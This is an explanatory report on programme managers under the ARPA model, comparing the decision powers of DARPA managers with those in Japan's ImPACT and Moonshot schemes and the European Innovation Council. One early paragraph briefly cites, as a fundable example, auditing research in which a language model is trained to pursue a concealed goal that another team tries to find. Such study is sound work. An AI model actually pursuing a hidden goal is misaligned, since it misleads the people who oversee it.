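# Programme managers on the ARPA model in the European Innovation Council and in Japan's ImPACT and Moonshot programmes

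## What a DARPA programme manager decides, and what committees decide elsewhere

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the arm of the US defence department that funds high-risk research. The Eisenhower administration founded it in 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It runs no laboratories and contracts the work to companies, universities and government research centres. DARPA hires programme managers for limited terms, each to shape and steer a set of research projects. About 100 of them oversee a budget of some $3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Research that DARPA funded led to the internet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers, and many of the agency's admirers credit the programme managers with these results.

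This arrangement is called the ARPA model because DARPA was named ARPA until 1972. It gives a few managers short terms and wide personal discretion, and the agency can stop their projects. The US government copied it for intelligence research in 2007 and for energy research in 2009. Japan adopted parts of it for ImPACT, which ran from 2014 to 2019, and for the Moonshot programme, which began in 2020. The European Union also adopted parts of it for the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds high-risk technology. The EIC took on its first manager for a specific field in 2020 and opened fully in 2021. In both Japan and the EU, committees, ministries or the European Commission kept some of the decisions that a DARPA manager would make.

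Such schemes could fund AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and faithful to human intentions, and to measure whether they are. In one type of experiment, one team trains a language model to pursue a concealed goal, and a second team that has not been told the goal tries to find it. Whether a Japanese or European manager could start a programme of such experiments depends on which decisions are the manager's own, and DARPA is the natural comparison.

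### From an idea to a running programme

A DARPA manager normally arrives with an idea for a new programme, and the agency asks applicants to submit a preliminary proposal for it with their résumé. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* gives the term as two years, with a possible extension to four, while older accounts give three to five years. *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency's essay on its own culture, reports that managers' identity badges showed their leaving dates.

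A newly hired DARPA programme manager still has to get a programme approved. Ranka, a manager there from 2008 to 2013, writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that this can take anywhere from a few weeks to years. In the meantime, managers read, visit laboratories and talk to the military. They often also fund "seedlings", small, quick studies that test whether the central idea could work at all. The pitch has to answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions left by George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. The manager must explain, without jargon, what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, where that falls short, what is new and who cares. The manager must also set out the risks, cost, duration and the "exams" that will show success halfway and at the end. The manager defends the answers first in one of the agency's technical offices and then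 before an agency-wide council, over months of revision. The director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA deliberately avoids a vote because it believes voting committees sometimes settle for the lowest common denominator.

Next the manager writes a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call for proposals that sets out the goal and the measures of success but leaves the method open. According to Ranka, writing and clearing the call takes about a month, teams have 45 to 60 days to reply, reviewing the replies takes two months, and signing contracts takes three. He puts the total at about six months from the director's approval to the first day of research, but the steps add up to nearly eight if none of them overlap.

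Jackel, in *Program Management at DARPA*, describes how he selected proposals for his programmes, which typically drew five to ten times as many as they could fund. He had perhaps a hundred to read. He appointed a handful of government employees to read them, ranked the proposals with their help and took the list to the director, who decided how far down the list to fund. Oyamada (小山田, 2015), in *革新的研究開発プログラムの制度・運営における課題*, a Japanese conference paper on running high-risk research programmes, describes a slightly different process, in which the reviewers write assessments and advise but take no part in the decision, the manager compiles the list, and the head of the technical office approves it. Jackel first gave his account at a workshop in Tokyo in February 2014 and Oyamada drew on the same workshop, so the two accounts are not independent.

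Because the manager draws up the list of projects, it can be a portfolio, a set that one person chooses and manages together because the projects approach one goal in different ways. If a technology needs several pieces of hardware and accompanying software, a programme might fund a separate team for each part, according to *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*. Ranka advises never limiting a programme to a single approach.

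The manager fixes milestones before the work starts and judges the teams against them. Jackel reported to his superiors about once a year on each programme and otherwise ran it largely as he saw fit. Ranka likens the director and the office director to a company board, which can correct a programme, end it or add money. Oyamada notes that managers can make teams compete or cooperate, and DARPA will revise a programme's goal when the original turns out to be wrong.

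Stopping a programme is normal at DARPA. ALASA, a programme to launch small satellites from aircraft, depended on a new propellant that tests showed to be dangerously volatile. Commercial launch firms were meanwhile making progress towards cheaper flights, and DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015. Failure does not necessarily count against the manager. DARPA named Chris Schulz its programme manager of the year for 2011, even though both test flights of his hypersonic glider ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty.

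### The committee route

At most public funders, expert panels score proposals and officials or governments approve the result. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, the European Commission drafts a list of topics with budgets and puts it to a committee of member-state representatives. Applicants write proposals on the published topics, and at least three outside experts normally score each one for excellence, impact and quality of implementation. A panel then settles a ranked list, and the Commission or one of its agencies funds from the top until the money runs out. The grant agreement fixes the partners and tasks, and a consortium has to request an amendment to change them substantially. The EIC also starts from expert scores, although it has programme managers.

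The process is much the same in Japan, though the bodies differ. A ministry sets the theme, an agency such as the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) publishes the call, and outside reviewers assess the proposals. The US National Science Foundation has a similar system. According to the Congressional Research Service, its programme managers generally inherit their programmes, must use peer-review panels, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings.

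Governments have good reasons for working this way. Applicants know the criteria in advance, no single official can send money to friends, and a minister can show parliament how each award was decided. DARPA's own past is a fair argument for such protections. In the 1960s and 1970s a manager might telephone a researcher, and the proposal that followed was "essentially approved before it came through the door", according to the historians Roland and Shiman, quoted by the Good Science Project. US law on competitive contracting later changed that. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) recounts how Project AGILE, a covert programme of weapons research for the Vietnam War, went on for over a decade without much scrutiny, and how its manager, William Godel, was eventually convicted of embezzlement.

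A conflict of interest can arise without anyone breaking a law. Benjamin Mann knew the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson from graduate school. From 2004 he ran a DARPA programme that paid for Carlsson's work on large data sets, and when he left the agency in 2010 he became a vice president of the company Carlsson had founded on the results. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, use this example to show how close the network of researchers and managers is. Panel rules exist to prevent this kind of sequence. The Congressional Research Service records two related complaints, that high turnover leads the agency to repeat old work and that managers who recruit their successors keep the job within one circle, mostly of men. DARPA's answer to the first is that newcomers who don't know an idea failed will try it again, sometimes after the technology has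 advanced enough for it to work.

A programme manager can fund a proposal that a committee's averaged scores would reject. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another 5, 5 and 1. A panel that funds by rank takes the first, which averages 4.0 against 3.7, but a manager who thinks the third reviewer is mistaken can take the second. Ranking also does nothing about overlap, since the top five proposals may be five versions of one approach. DARPA tells of an engineer who promised vehicle armour that would improve survival in roadside bombings by a factor of five. The experts it consulted thought a factor of two was probably the limit and advised rejection, but DARPA funded the work and reports a factor of ten. This is the agency's own account, and cases where the experts were right are less likely to be retold. Speed is a simpler argument for managers, since someone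 with four years in the job cannot spend two of them waiting for a call to open.

### Five decisions

Discretion here means the power to decide without a committee's agreement. A scheme can give a programme manager discretion over some decisions and not others, so it helps to consider five separately: the topic, the teams, the money, changes to the work, and termination. DARPA divides these decisions roughly as follows.

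| Decision | What the manager does | Whose agreement the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Proposes a programme and argues for it | Director and deputy director |
| Teams | Leads the review and draws up the list | Office director or director |
| Money | Runs the programme's budget and shifts funds between teams | Director, for the total |
| Change | Adjusts tasks and milestones as results come in | Little day to day; superiors can order corrections |
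| Termination | Judges that a project has failed and moves to stop it | Office director and director, on the stricter account |

A DARPA programme manager therefore needs approval from one or two named bosses, who are typically former programme managers and can give it in a meeting.

Accounts differ most on who can end a project. Oyamada writes that the manager can stop one on his or her own judgement, while the Congressional Research Service says in a footnote that the office director and DARPA's director must agree to support or end a project. They may be describing different things, since "project" sometimes means one team's contract and sometimes a whole programme.

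The table overstates the manager's role in choosing topics. Cheney and Van Atta traced the origins of nine DARPA programmes and found no single process. Stealth aircraft, perhaps the agency's most celebrated military success, began when a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, mentioned the idea to the deputy head of a DARPA office, which then assigned a manager to canvass the aircraft makers. Tony Tether, director from 2001, shaped many programmes himself. Managers with their own ideas were more common in the offices closest to basic science. Congress also puts conditions on the money. It once authorised a lump sum but now expects an annual budget for each programme.

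### What the evidence supports

The best evidence that discretion matters comes from how managers behave at ARPA-E, the energy agency on the same model. Yerger summarises two studies by Goldstein and Kearney. The first, from 2017, found that ARPA-E managers tended to choose projects on which outside reviewers agreed less. The second, from 2020, found that while projects were under way, managers often raised the budgets of those that did well and cut or ended those that did badly. So managers with discretion use it, in the way the model's defenders would predict. This does not show whether their choices turned out better than a panel's would have. Testing that would require running both methods on the same pool of proposals and waiting some years.

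DARPA's record cannot fill that gap. Ranka estimates that five to ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass to users, so DARPA's reputation rests on a few successes, and nobody knows how many of them a different system would have missed. Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, defends the model but acknowledges the historian Alex Roland's objection that the case for copying DARPA rests on "two unprovable assumptions": that the agency has succeeded, and that others can know the reasons and reproduce them. Bonvillian replies with a multivolume study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, which documents DARPA's part in a series of major technologies. The study supports the first assumption better than the second. He also points out that DARPA could choose from many experts because the United States already had federal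 laboratories, strong universities and corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs. A government that copies only the managers does not reproduce those institutions.

Yerger doubts that DARPA is a model for other governments. He argues that its autonomy has eroded. Since 1972 Congress has watched its spending more closely, the military has pushed its work towards immediate military needs, and the choice of director has come to depend on which administration is in office. From 2001 the agency gave its main contracts almost exclusively to established firms, with universities and start-ups working under them. In his account, DARPA is protected by its small size and its position at the edge of government, and expansion would remove both advantages.

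He also uses a count by the writer Ben Reinhardt, who sorted the successes that DARPA advertises and placed over 70 per cent of the exceptional ones before 1972. Yerger warns that the Cold War may explain the pattern just as well as autonomy does, and older successes have had longer to become famous. If the count is meaningful, it is a problem for agencies that copy DARPA's later methods. Managers before 1972 had more freedom from Congress, but they also interfered less with their researchers. Heilmeier introduced his questions and the close tracking of progress around 1975, after most of the results that made the agency famous.

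Cheney and Van Atta ask would-be imitators, "which DARPA does one want to copy?" They suggest that a new organisation without an established community of researchers around it might learn more from the agency's early days than from its present form. They wrote the study for NEDO, a Japanese government body that funds energy and industrial technology, and finished it in March 2016, when ImPACT was about two years old.

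## How Japan designed ImPACT and chose sixteen managers, 2009–2015

The Japanese government had decided which parts of DARPA to copy, and had added them to a scheme of its own, before Cheney and Van Atta finished their study. ImPACT (Impulsing Paradigm Change through Disruptive Technologies) succeeded FIRST (the Funding Program for World-Leading Innovative R&D on Science and Technology). The cabinet of Taro Aso announced FIRST in April 2009 as part of its response to the financial crisis. FIRST ran from that year until early 2014 and gave 30 leading researchers large sums to spend over several years. Researchers could propose work in any field.

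The selection was hasty. In September 2009 Kan Suzuki, a deputy education minister in the government that had just replaced Aso's, objected that ten-minute hearings had decided awards of this size, and said that many researchers were angry about it. Adachi (足立, 2021) quotes him in *日本の科学技術イノベーションに関する政策過程の検討*, which traces how FIRST led to ImPACT.

Researchers were happier with the funding terms. They had long wanted grants that they could carry over from one budget year to the next, and no Japanese scheme had offered these before FIRST, which placed its money in a multi-year fund. Each leading researcher also had a support organisation that took over the paperwork. ImPACT kept both features. Parliament amended the law governing JST, the agency that would administer the programme, and the education ministry's grant rules of March 2014 provided ¥55 billion for a fund there that could run until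 March 2019. About 100 JST staff worked on the administration at its peak, according to one of Adachi's interviews.

ImPACT took the role of programme manager from DARPA. Under FIRST a leading researcher pursued his or her own project, whereas an ImPACT manager would plan a programme, choose the institutions to carry it out and divide the money among them. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which the prime minister chairs, ran ImPACT. CSTI's later evaluation of the programme, *革新的研究開発推進プログラム（ImPACT）終了時評価報告書* (総合科学技術・イノベーション会議, 2020), describes it as combining FIRST's advantages with DARPA-style managers.

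### Who wanted a Japanese DARPA

The first requests for a new programme came from business. In October 2010 Keidanren, the federation of Japan's large companies, proposed giving the council stronger powers and its own budget programme, with FIRST as the example. It renewed the campaign in January 2013, weeks after Shinzo Abe returned as prime minister, asking for a successor to FIRST and for company people to lead projects. According to Adachi, Keidanren also requested a budget line to support research in the way DARPA does, in its proposal of 19 February 2013 on intellectual property policy. Sadayuki Sakakibara of the materials company Toray pressed similar points in the government's new Industrial Competitiveness Council.

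Kazuo Kyuma (久間和生), formerly of Mitsubishi Electric, turned these requests into a programme. He had held a post on Keidanren's industrial technology committee, and in October 2012 he told an education ministry panel that Japan needed to set research priorities from the top down. He became a full-time member of the council in March 2013. On 23 April he attended a council meeting chaired by Abe, where, according to Adachi, he attributed DARPA's success partly to its programme managers. He visited DARPA twice while the government was designing the programme, and in 2014 he became chair of the expert panel that screened ImPACT's managers.

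All this suited the Abe government, which treated innovation as a source of economic growth and wanted the council to direct research policy more firmly. In June 2013 the cabinet approved a strategy that included the new programme. In July the council's budget guidance, *平成26年度 科学技術に関する予算等の資源配分の方針* (2013), set the aim of making Japan the country best suited to innovation. The council presented ImPACT as one of its "three arrows", alongside a new budget meeting and SIP, a sister programme for research with a clearer route to market. In the *CISTEC Journal* in 2015, Osaki called ImPACT a stimulant for an economy that had stagnated for two decades.

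Adachi concludes that Keidanren's proposals became policy almost as written. One piece of evidence is that three of the 30 researchers in charge under FIRST came from companies, compared with five of ImPACT's sixteen managers. The sequence of events also fits, but the committee that worked out the design published the minutes of only one of its meetings on the subject. Adachi filled in the rest by interviewing three people, one each from the Cabinet Office, the education ministry and JST. Council members were already talking about DARPA at the first recorded discussions of a successor to FIRST, so the committee may never have seriously considered a different model.

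### One application for a person and an idea

DARPA managers are agency staff, and their programmes take shape inside the agency. Japan had no such post and nobody with experience of it, so the council advertised publicly for managers and asked applicants to include a research idea in the same application. As CSTI acknowledges in its evaluation, reviewers therefore had to judge a candidate's abilities and record together with the proposed programme.

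The contrast is slightly overstated, because DARPA also asks applicants for a preliminary proposal. The bigger difference is that DARPA hires the manager first and can still reject the programme later, whereas the Japanese government committed to the person and the idea at the same time. All sixteen people it appointed ran programmes.

Under the basic policy that the council adopted on 14 February 2014, selectors were to look for a good producer and not dwell on the details of the research. JST's *Background to the establishment of ImPACT* uses the same film-industry language, describing managers as "producers" who choose a "cast of researchers". Candidates had to show experience or potential in managing research and bringing it to market. Their idea had to be too risky for any other scheme, but they also had to explain, with reasons, how it could reach commercial use.

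They could not propose just anything. The council set five themes:

- manufacturing freed from limits on resources
- ways of living that save energy
- a society that goes beyond today's information networks
- a comfortable life in an ageing country with few births
- protection against natural disasters

The science and technology minister, Ichita Yamamoto, explained in his launch slides that the council had kept the themes broad to admit varied technical approaches and bold proposals. Nearly any applied project could fit one of them, so managers had real freedom over their topic when applying. But a team that reviewed the scheme in 2018 reported that such broad themes made it hard to picture concrete results or attract outside interest.

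### Two rounds of selection

The first call opened on 7 March 2014. Officials held briefings in seven places over the next two weeks, and by 31 March they had received 180 short applications from 179 people. Of the applicants, 86 came from universities, 59 from industry, 20 from public bodies and 14 from elsewhere. The call was also published in English, and foreigners could apply provided they moved to Japan.

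Eleven general reviewers read the short applications and checked them against the purpose of the scheme. On 24 April the expert panel picked 127 for detailed review. The detailed papers were due the same day, so some of the 53 rejected applicants had probably already written theirs. The general reviewers and 24 technical specialists then assessed the candidates and their technical cases. The panel chose 31 people, who were interviewed over three days in late May. On 12 June a council led by the minister chose twelve of them, and CSTI appointed them on 24 June.

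The selection took about three and a half months and led to twelve appointments from 180 applications, a success rate of roughly 7 per cent. It was much more thorough than FIRST's ten-minute hearings, and Adachi found no public row like the one FIRST had caused. But the meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot tell how often a strong candidate lost because of a weak idea, or the reverse.

CSTI decided in April 2015 to look for more managers and changed the procedure. Applicants now had seven weeks, up from about three for the first group, and uploaded everything at once. The panel cut the 76 applications to 33 after a first reading, and 31 technical reviewers checked the science. The panel again interviewed 31 people, but this time it called five back for a second interview solely to reassess the person. CSTI appointed four of them on 18 September 2015.

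Five of the twelve managers chosen in the first round came from companies, but none of the four chosen in 2015 did. The manufacturing theme received the most applications in both rounds, 55 and then 33. Energy saving received only 15 and then 5, and gained no manager in 2015.

### Programme shaping and the first allocations

Before their research plans could be approved, newly appointed managers went through a stage called *tsukurikomi* in Japanese, or programme shaping. Each manager took outside advice, chose institutions and turned the idea from the application into a plan with a budget. CSTI's expert members reviewed the first twelve managers' research concepts, lists of institutions and budgets in four closed meetings between 15 July and 14 October 2014. The ministerial council approved the plans in two batches, on 2 and 30 October.

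Shaping could change a programme's content. Hiroyuki Noji, who wanted to build artificial cells in tiny chambers, had left genome synthesis out of his plan because he thought it too difficult. During shaping, his assistant found a research group that could do it. The work was added to the plan, and CSTI's evaluation lists it among the programme's leading results. Noji belonged to the second group, whose plans had won approval by 3 March 2016. Outside advisers had joined the review meetings by then.

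The operating rules of 27 February 2014 suggested a total of ¥3–5 billion for each manager. The first twelve managers received ¥2.97–4 billion each, and the last four received ¥1.5 billion each, perhaps because they had only about three years left before the fund closed. The table gives these first allocations, with the names as they appear in JST's English brochure, *Impulsing PAradigm Change through disruptive Technologies Program* (2016).

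| Manager | Aim of the programme | First allocation (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| *Appointed June 2014* | | |
| Kohzo Ito | Thin but tough polymers for cars | 3.5 |
| Keisuke Goda | A machine that finds particular cells quickly and accurately | 3.0 |
| Yuji Sano (Toshiba) | Much smaller high-power and X-ray lasers | 3.0 |
| Masashi Sahashi | Computers that hold data without power | 4.0 |
| Yoshiyuki Sankai | Robotic aids to end heavy nursing care | 3.49 |
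| Takane Suzuki (Kojima Press) | Artificial proteins that outperform spider silk | 3.0 |
| Satoshi Tadokoro | Robots for disaster zones | 3.5 |
| Reiko Fujita (Toshiba) | Turning long-lived nuclear waste into short-lived or stable material | 3.4 |
| Reiko Miyata | Sensors for minute traces of harmful substances | 3.0 |
| Takayuki Yagi (Canon) | Three-dimensional imaging with light and ultrasound | 2.97 |
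| Yoshinori Yamakawa (NTT Data's research institute) | A new industry based on brain data | 3.0 |
| Yoshihisa Yamamoto | A quantum device that works alongside ordinary computers | 3.0 |
| *Appointed September 2015* | | |
| Seiko Shirasaka | Small radar satellites for observation on demand | 1.5 |
| Hiroyuki Noji | Artificial cell reactors for biotechnology | 1.5 |
| Kanako Harada | Body models with sensors, to stand in for human and animal subjects | 1.5 |
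| Hiroshi Harada | A very large data platform for health care and factories | 1.5 |

The allocations totalled about ¥44.9 billion. That left about ¥10 billion in the fund for other costs and for later increases, which the councils would decide.

### Three councils above the manager

The prime minister chaired CSTI, which set the themes, appointed the managers and could dismiss them. Below it, the Promotion Council approved research plans and each programme's total budget. The science and technology minister chaired this council, which also included a deputy minister, a parliamentary secretary and CSTI's expert members. At the third level was an expert panel, where CSTI's expert members and outside specialists screened applicants and followed the managers' progress. Much of the detailed questioning took place in separate review meetings.

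CSTI's expert members therefore sat at every level. A manager who had persuaded them once had a good chance of persuading them again, but a manager who appealed to the next level faced largely the same people. The three bodies below CSTI, counting the review meetings, met 24 times in the first fiscal year.

The rules were meant to protect managers from interference. Managers reported to the expert panel about every six months, and the panel could ask for improvements, but it was supposed to avoid detailed demands and remember that the scheme existed to give managers bold powers. It was to step in when a programme looked unlikely to have enough impact, or when something was improper for a government project. If a manager ignored a request, or the hoped-for results seemed out of reach, the panel could propose dismissal to the Promotion Council, and CSTI would decide.

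This last ground is hard to reconcile with the programme's instruction to managers not to fear failure. The goals of ambitious research often look out of reach halfway through, and CSTI acknowledged in its evaluation that the scheme had no explicit standard for how much failure to tolerate, so much depended on the individual evaluator.

### Part-time managers and familiar partners

Managers became employees of JST and in principle worked full time, but the operating rules allowed two exceptions. Managers from universities could spend up to 10 per cent of their time on academic duties there. Managers from universities or public institutes could also spend up to 10 per cent on research inside the programme, if the selectors agreed that this would be extremely effective. University staff could combine the two, up to 20 per cent in total. The Japanese call someone who both runs a programme and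 does research in it a "playing manager".

The rules treated part-time service as an exception, yet ten of the sixteen managers served part-time, including everyone from a university. Adachi attributes this to lower job mobility in Japan. Someone who leaves a post to join DARPA expects to find another afterwards, but a Japanese professor who gave up a chair for less than five years at JST had much less reason to expect that. Without the exception, the scheme would probably have lost many of its academic candidates.

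Managers who kept a university post were also likely to want to fund their own colleagues, which the rules allowed only with the Promotion Council's consent. A manager needed consent to fund any institution where the researcher in charge was the manager, a relative, a colleague from the manager's home institution or a close collaborator from the previous five years. The same applied if the researcher had been the manager's teacher, student, employer or employee for ten years or more in total. The manager needed consent again to change such a partner's funding, and the Promotion Council also had to approve any institution outside Japan. It was to agree only if the partner was truly necessary to the programme's goal.

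For every other institution, the manager made a choice and reported it to the expert panel for confirmation. The rules did not require an open call, so on paper an ImPACT manager had more freedom in choosing institutions than a DARPA manager. But the best researchers in a specialised field are often former collaborators, so the stricter procedure applied to many of the people a manager would think of first.

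Once work had begun, the basic policy let the manager speed up, slow down, stop or redirect research, and rework the programme if an unexpected result promised more than the original goal. JST had to write contracts with institutions that allowed such changes. If the partners could not settle a patent dispute, the manager's decision was final while the programme lasted.

The table sets out the five decisions as the rules of 2014 divided them.

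| Decision | What the ImPACT manager does | Whose agreement the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Proposes a programme under one of five set themes | Expert panel, Promotion Council and CSTI at appointment; Promotion Council again for the full plan |
| Teams | Chooses institutions, with no duty to hold an open call | Expert panel confirms; Promotion Council approves partners with ties to the manager and partners abroad |
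| Money | Divides the programme's budget among institutions and across years | Promotion Council, for the total and for changes that affect partners with ties to the manager |
| Change | Speeds up, slows down or redirects research | None for ordinary changes, though the expert panel can ask for improvements |
| Termination | Stops individual projects | None for a project; only CSTI can dismiss the manager |

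## How Moonshot placed directors above the managers, 2018–2026

In June 2018, when ImPACT had less than a year left, expert members of CSTI called for a new programme of "moonshot" research. CSTI and the Headquarters for Healthcare Policy, its counterpart for medical research, adopted an outline of it on 20 December. Under the Moonshot Research and Development Program, the government sets a small number of goals for 2040 or 2050. A funding agency appoints a Program Director for each goal and recruits managers by open call to run projects under that director. ImPACT's sixteen managers had no director above them and answered directly to the councils.

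CSTI's *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018) credits ImPACT's managers with significant results in a very short time. It also records complaints that some of the research was not daring or original enough and that foreign researchers had taken too little part. Meanwhile, the United States, the European Union and China were investing far more in high-risk research. The government wanted to steer related projects together and adjust them as work abroad advanced. In ImPACT, nobody below the councils could do this.

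The official title also narrowed, from programme manager in ImPACT to project manager in Moonshot. A Moonshot project is still large, with many research groups and its own budget, and its manager does much of what an ImPACT programme manager did.

### Ten goals and four agencies

CSTI set the first six goals in January 2020, and the Headquarters for Healthcare Policy added a seventh that July. CSTI added two more in September 2021 and a tenth in December 2023. The target year is 2050 for every goal except Goal 7, which has a target of 2040. The table lists the directors named in the programme's 2026 brochure.

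| Goal | Aim | Director | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, chiefly through remote-controlled avatars | Norihiro Hagita | JST |
| 2 | Predict and prevent disease at a very early stage | Gen Sobue | JST |
| 3 | Build AI robots that learn and act by themselves alongside people | Yasuo Kuniyoshi | JST |
| 4 | Recycle resources so as to restore the global environment | Kenji Yamaji | NEDO |
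| 5 | Supply food sustainably by using neglected biological functions | Fumiaki Yoshizawa | BRAIN |
| 6 | Build a general-purpose quantum computer that tolerates errors | Masahiro Kitagawa | JST |
| 7 | Overcome major diseases so that people can enjoy life to 100 without health worries | Toshio Hirano | AMED |
| 8 | Control typhoons and heavy rain | Takemasa Miyoshi | JST |
| 9 | Increase peace of mind and vitality | Seiji Kumagai | JST |
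| 10 | Put fusion energy to many uses | Zensho Yoshida | JST |

JST works in the education ministry's field, NEDO in industry, BRAIN in agriculture and AMED in medicine. Each agency holds its own multi-year fund, as JST did for ImPACT. JST's fund stood at ¥315.5 billion in May 2025, NEDO's at ¥50.4 billion a month later and BRAIN's at ¥12.8 billion in May 2026. Without the health goal, Goal 7, these come to about ¥379 billion, nearly seven times ImPACT's ¥55 billion. AMED's fund is larger, at ¥658.2 billion, but it also pays for vaccines and other drug development, so its total does not show how much goes to Goal 7. JST's money averages ¥45 billion for each of its seven goals, about as much as ImPACT gave its sixteen managers in total, although a Moonshot goal can run for ten years.

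The budget has grown unevenly, with new goals and occasional large additions. Around 2024 the government gave Goal 7 more money for dementia research, and AMED took on three more projects. The agriculture ministry has requested ¥5.7 billion for Goal 5 for fiscal year 2027, after ¥100 million the year before. Ministries may ask for very little between such additions, so a single year's budget is a poor guide to overall funding.

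The brochure lists 68 managers for Goals 1 to 8. All work at Japanese institutions, and only one, Ryota Kanai of ATR, has a company as main employer. ATR is a research institute organised as a company. Five of ImPACT's sixteen managers came from companies. Kohzo Ito, who ran ImPACT's programme on tough polymers, now leads a Goal 4 project on plastics that break down in the sea. He is one of eleven managers under a director, whereas ImPACT's sixteen managers were under the councils.

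### From a goal to a running project

The Cabinet Office and three ministries adopted the operating rules, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の運用・評価指針*, in February 2020 and last revised them in August 2025. Goal 7 has its own nearly identical version, the Cabinet Office's *Guidelines for Operation and Evaluation of the Moonshot R&D Program* (2020), in which the healthcare headquarters takes CSTI's place.

Before CSTI chose the first six goals, a Visionary Council of outside experts discussed the options from March to July 2019, and the government invited the public to suggest problems to solve and futures to aim for. For Goals 8 and 9, teams made up mainly of younger researchers spent the first half of 2021 studying what new goals the pandemic might call for. Once CSTI has set a goal, the responsible ministries write a "research concept" that names the fields to work in, and they can revise it later.

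The agency then appoints the director for a five-year term, which can be renewed. The rules require an open call for managers but not for directors. Directors may not run projects or do research within their own goal. Managers may keep other jobs, and the agency decides how much time they must give the project. ImPACT had allowed part-time managers as an exception. Moonshot in effect made them normal practice and put directors above them.

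The agency consults the director before it selects managers, but it must also consult a panel of outside experts. Candidates need a wide network, the ability to lead, a daring project and a plausible explanation of how it could reach the goal by 2050. As in ImPACT, applicants put forward both themselves and an idea.

Next, the director drafts a portfolio of projects and sets out how to divide the money among them. As a rule, the portfolio must combine different approaches to the same goal. In Goal 6, for example, five of the nine projects try to build a quantum computer in different ways (with superconducting circuits, silicon, trapped ions, neutral atoms and light), while the other four work on error correction, networks and applications. A director might pair a project that will probably fail but would matter greatly if it succeeded with one that will probably produce something modest,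 and weigh both the odds and the reward when dividing the money. A promising idea with unresolved technical questions can start as a small feasibility study.

The director drafts the portfolio, but the agency makes the final decision. A strategy council with members from industry, research and the ministries approves or advises on the mix of projects and the broad division of funds. Managers then go through a shaping stage, as ImPACT's managers did, but under the director's instructions. Each writes a plan that sets the project's targets and schedule, names its institutions and divides its money among them.

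### What the manager lost

The table compares the five decisions in the two schemes.

| Decision | ImPACT | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Manager proposes a programme under one of five loose themes; councils approve it | CSTI sets the goal and ministries the fields; manager proposes a project within them |
| Teams | Manager chooses; Promotion Council approves partners with ties to the manager and partners abroad | Manager chooses under the director's guidance; agency rules on conflicts of interest |
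| Money | Manager divides a programme budget that the Promotion Council has set | Director drafts the division among projects and the agency decides; manager divides the project's share |
| Change | Manager speeds up, slows down or redirects research | Manager does so within the project; director does so across projects |
| Termination | Manager stops individual projects; only CSTI can dismiss the manager | Agency ends projects after consulting the director; CSTI or the healthcare headquarters can end a goal |

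Managers lost the most freedom in choosing a topic. An applicant to Goal 6 has to work on quantum computers, a far tighter limit than any of ImPACT's themes. Within the project, managers kept much the same freedom. They can still speed up, slow down or redirect individual pieces of work "with their own authority and responsibilities", in the English wording of the health guidelines, though the same sentence puts them under the director's direction.

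Managers are also easier to replace, and replacing one no longer requires a decision by CSTI. If the director judges that a manager is not doing the job, the agency must promptly reorganise the project, and it can choose a successor without an open call.

Moonshot's rule on partners with ties to the manager is looser than ImPACT's. ImPACT had a fixed list of suspect ties, whereas in Moonshot the agency judges whether a tie is necessary and reasonable, because a uniform standard might keep Japan's best researchers out.

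Moonshot gave its directors the power to assemble competing approaches, which a DARPA programme manager holds. But a director does not choose the goal, needs the agency's agreement on money and usually has another job. Sobue is a university president, and Yamaji heads a research institute. Directors can also have little personal discretion over money. Sobue told the strategy council in 2026 that he planned to spend about ¥10 million a year at his own discretion on good collaborations by young researchers, a very small amount for a goal with some 1,300 researchers.

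### Reviews in years three, five, eight and ten

Outside experts review each goal and its projects in the third and fifth years, and in the eighth and tenth if the goal continues. In the other years, the agency does the assessment. It reports the results to the strategy council and then, after consulting the director, decides whether to continue, change or end each project. The rules also make stopping hopeless projects one of the director's duties, so the director can propose ending one at any time, but the agency has the formal power to do so.

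The fifth year is the main stage gate, because CSTI then decides whether the whole goal continues. According to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 CSTI５年目評価実施要領* (2024), which sets out the procedure, CSTI should judge progress towards the goal and leave aside that of single projects. Goals 8 and 9 are going through the process now, on a timetable that the Cabinet Office updated in July 2026:

- February and March: the director and outside advisers review the projects
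- 13 March: the strategy council hears a progress report
- April: a technical panel reviews each goal
- June: a governing committee makes an overall assessment
- 14 July: the strategy council gives advice
- 23 July: CSTI's expert members question the directors and JST
- September or October: the expert members discuss a draft verdict
- October to December: CSTI decides

Moonshot needs most of a year to decide on a goal, whereas a DARPA director can end a programme in one meeting. Some people also take part in the Moonshot process more than once: three of the seven outside members who attended the strategy council in March also sat on CSTI. Unlike ImPACT's review meetings, though, the strategy council's sessions are streamed and their minutes published.

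All seven goals reviewed in their fifth year have been continued. CSTI continued Goals 4 and 5 in June 2024 and Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 in November 2025, when the healthcare headquarters also continued Goal 7. CSTI's praise for Goal 5 was limited to the originality of parts of the research, and it asked for a more flexible portfolio and more young researchers. It changed the targets of all four goals that it continued in 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, CSTI raised Goal 1's targets because the goal had done better than expected, and Goal 3 would rebuild its research teams around general-purpose robots. The threat of closing a goal has not been tested, but this does not prove that the reviews are lenient, since a director is supposed to drop weak projects before a whole goal is in danger.

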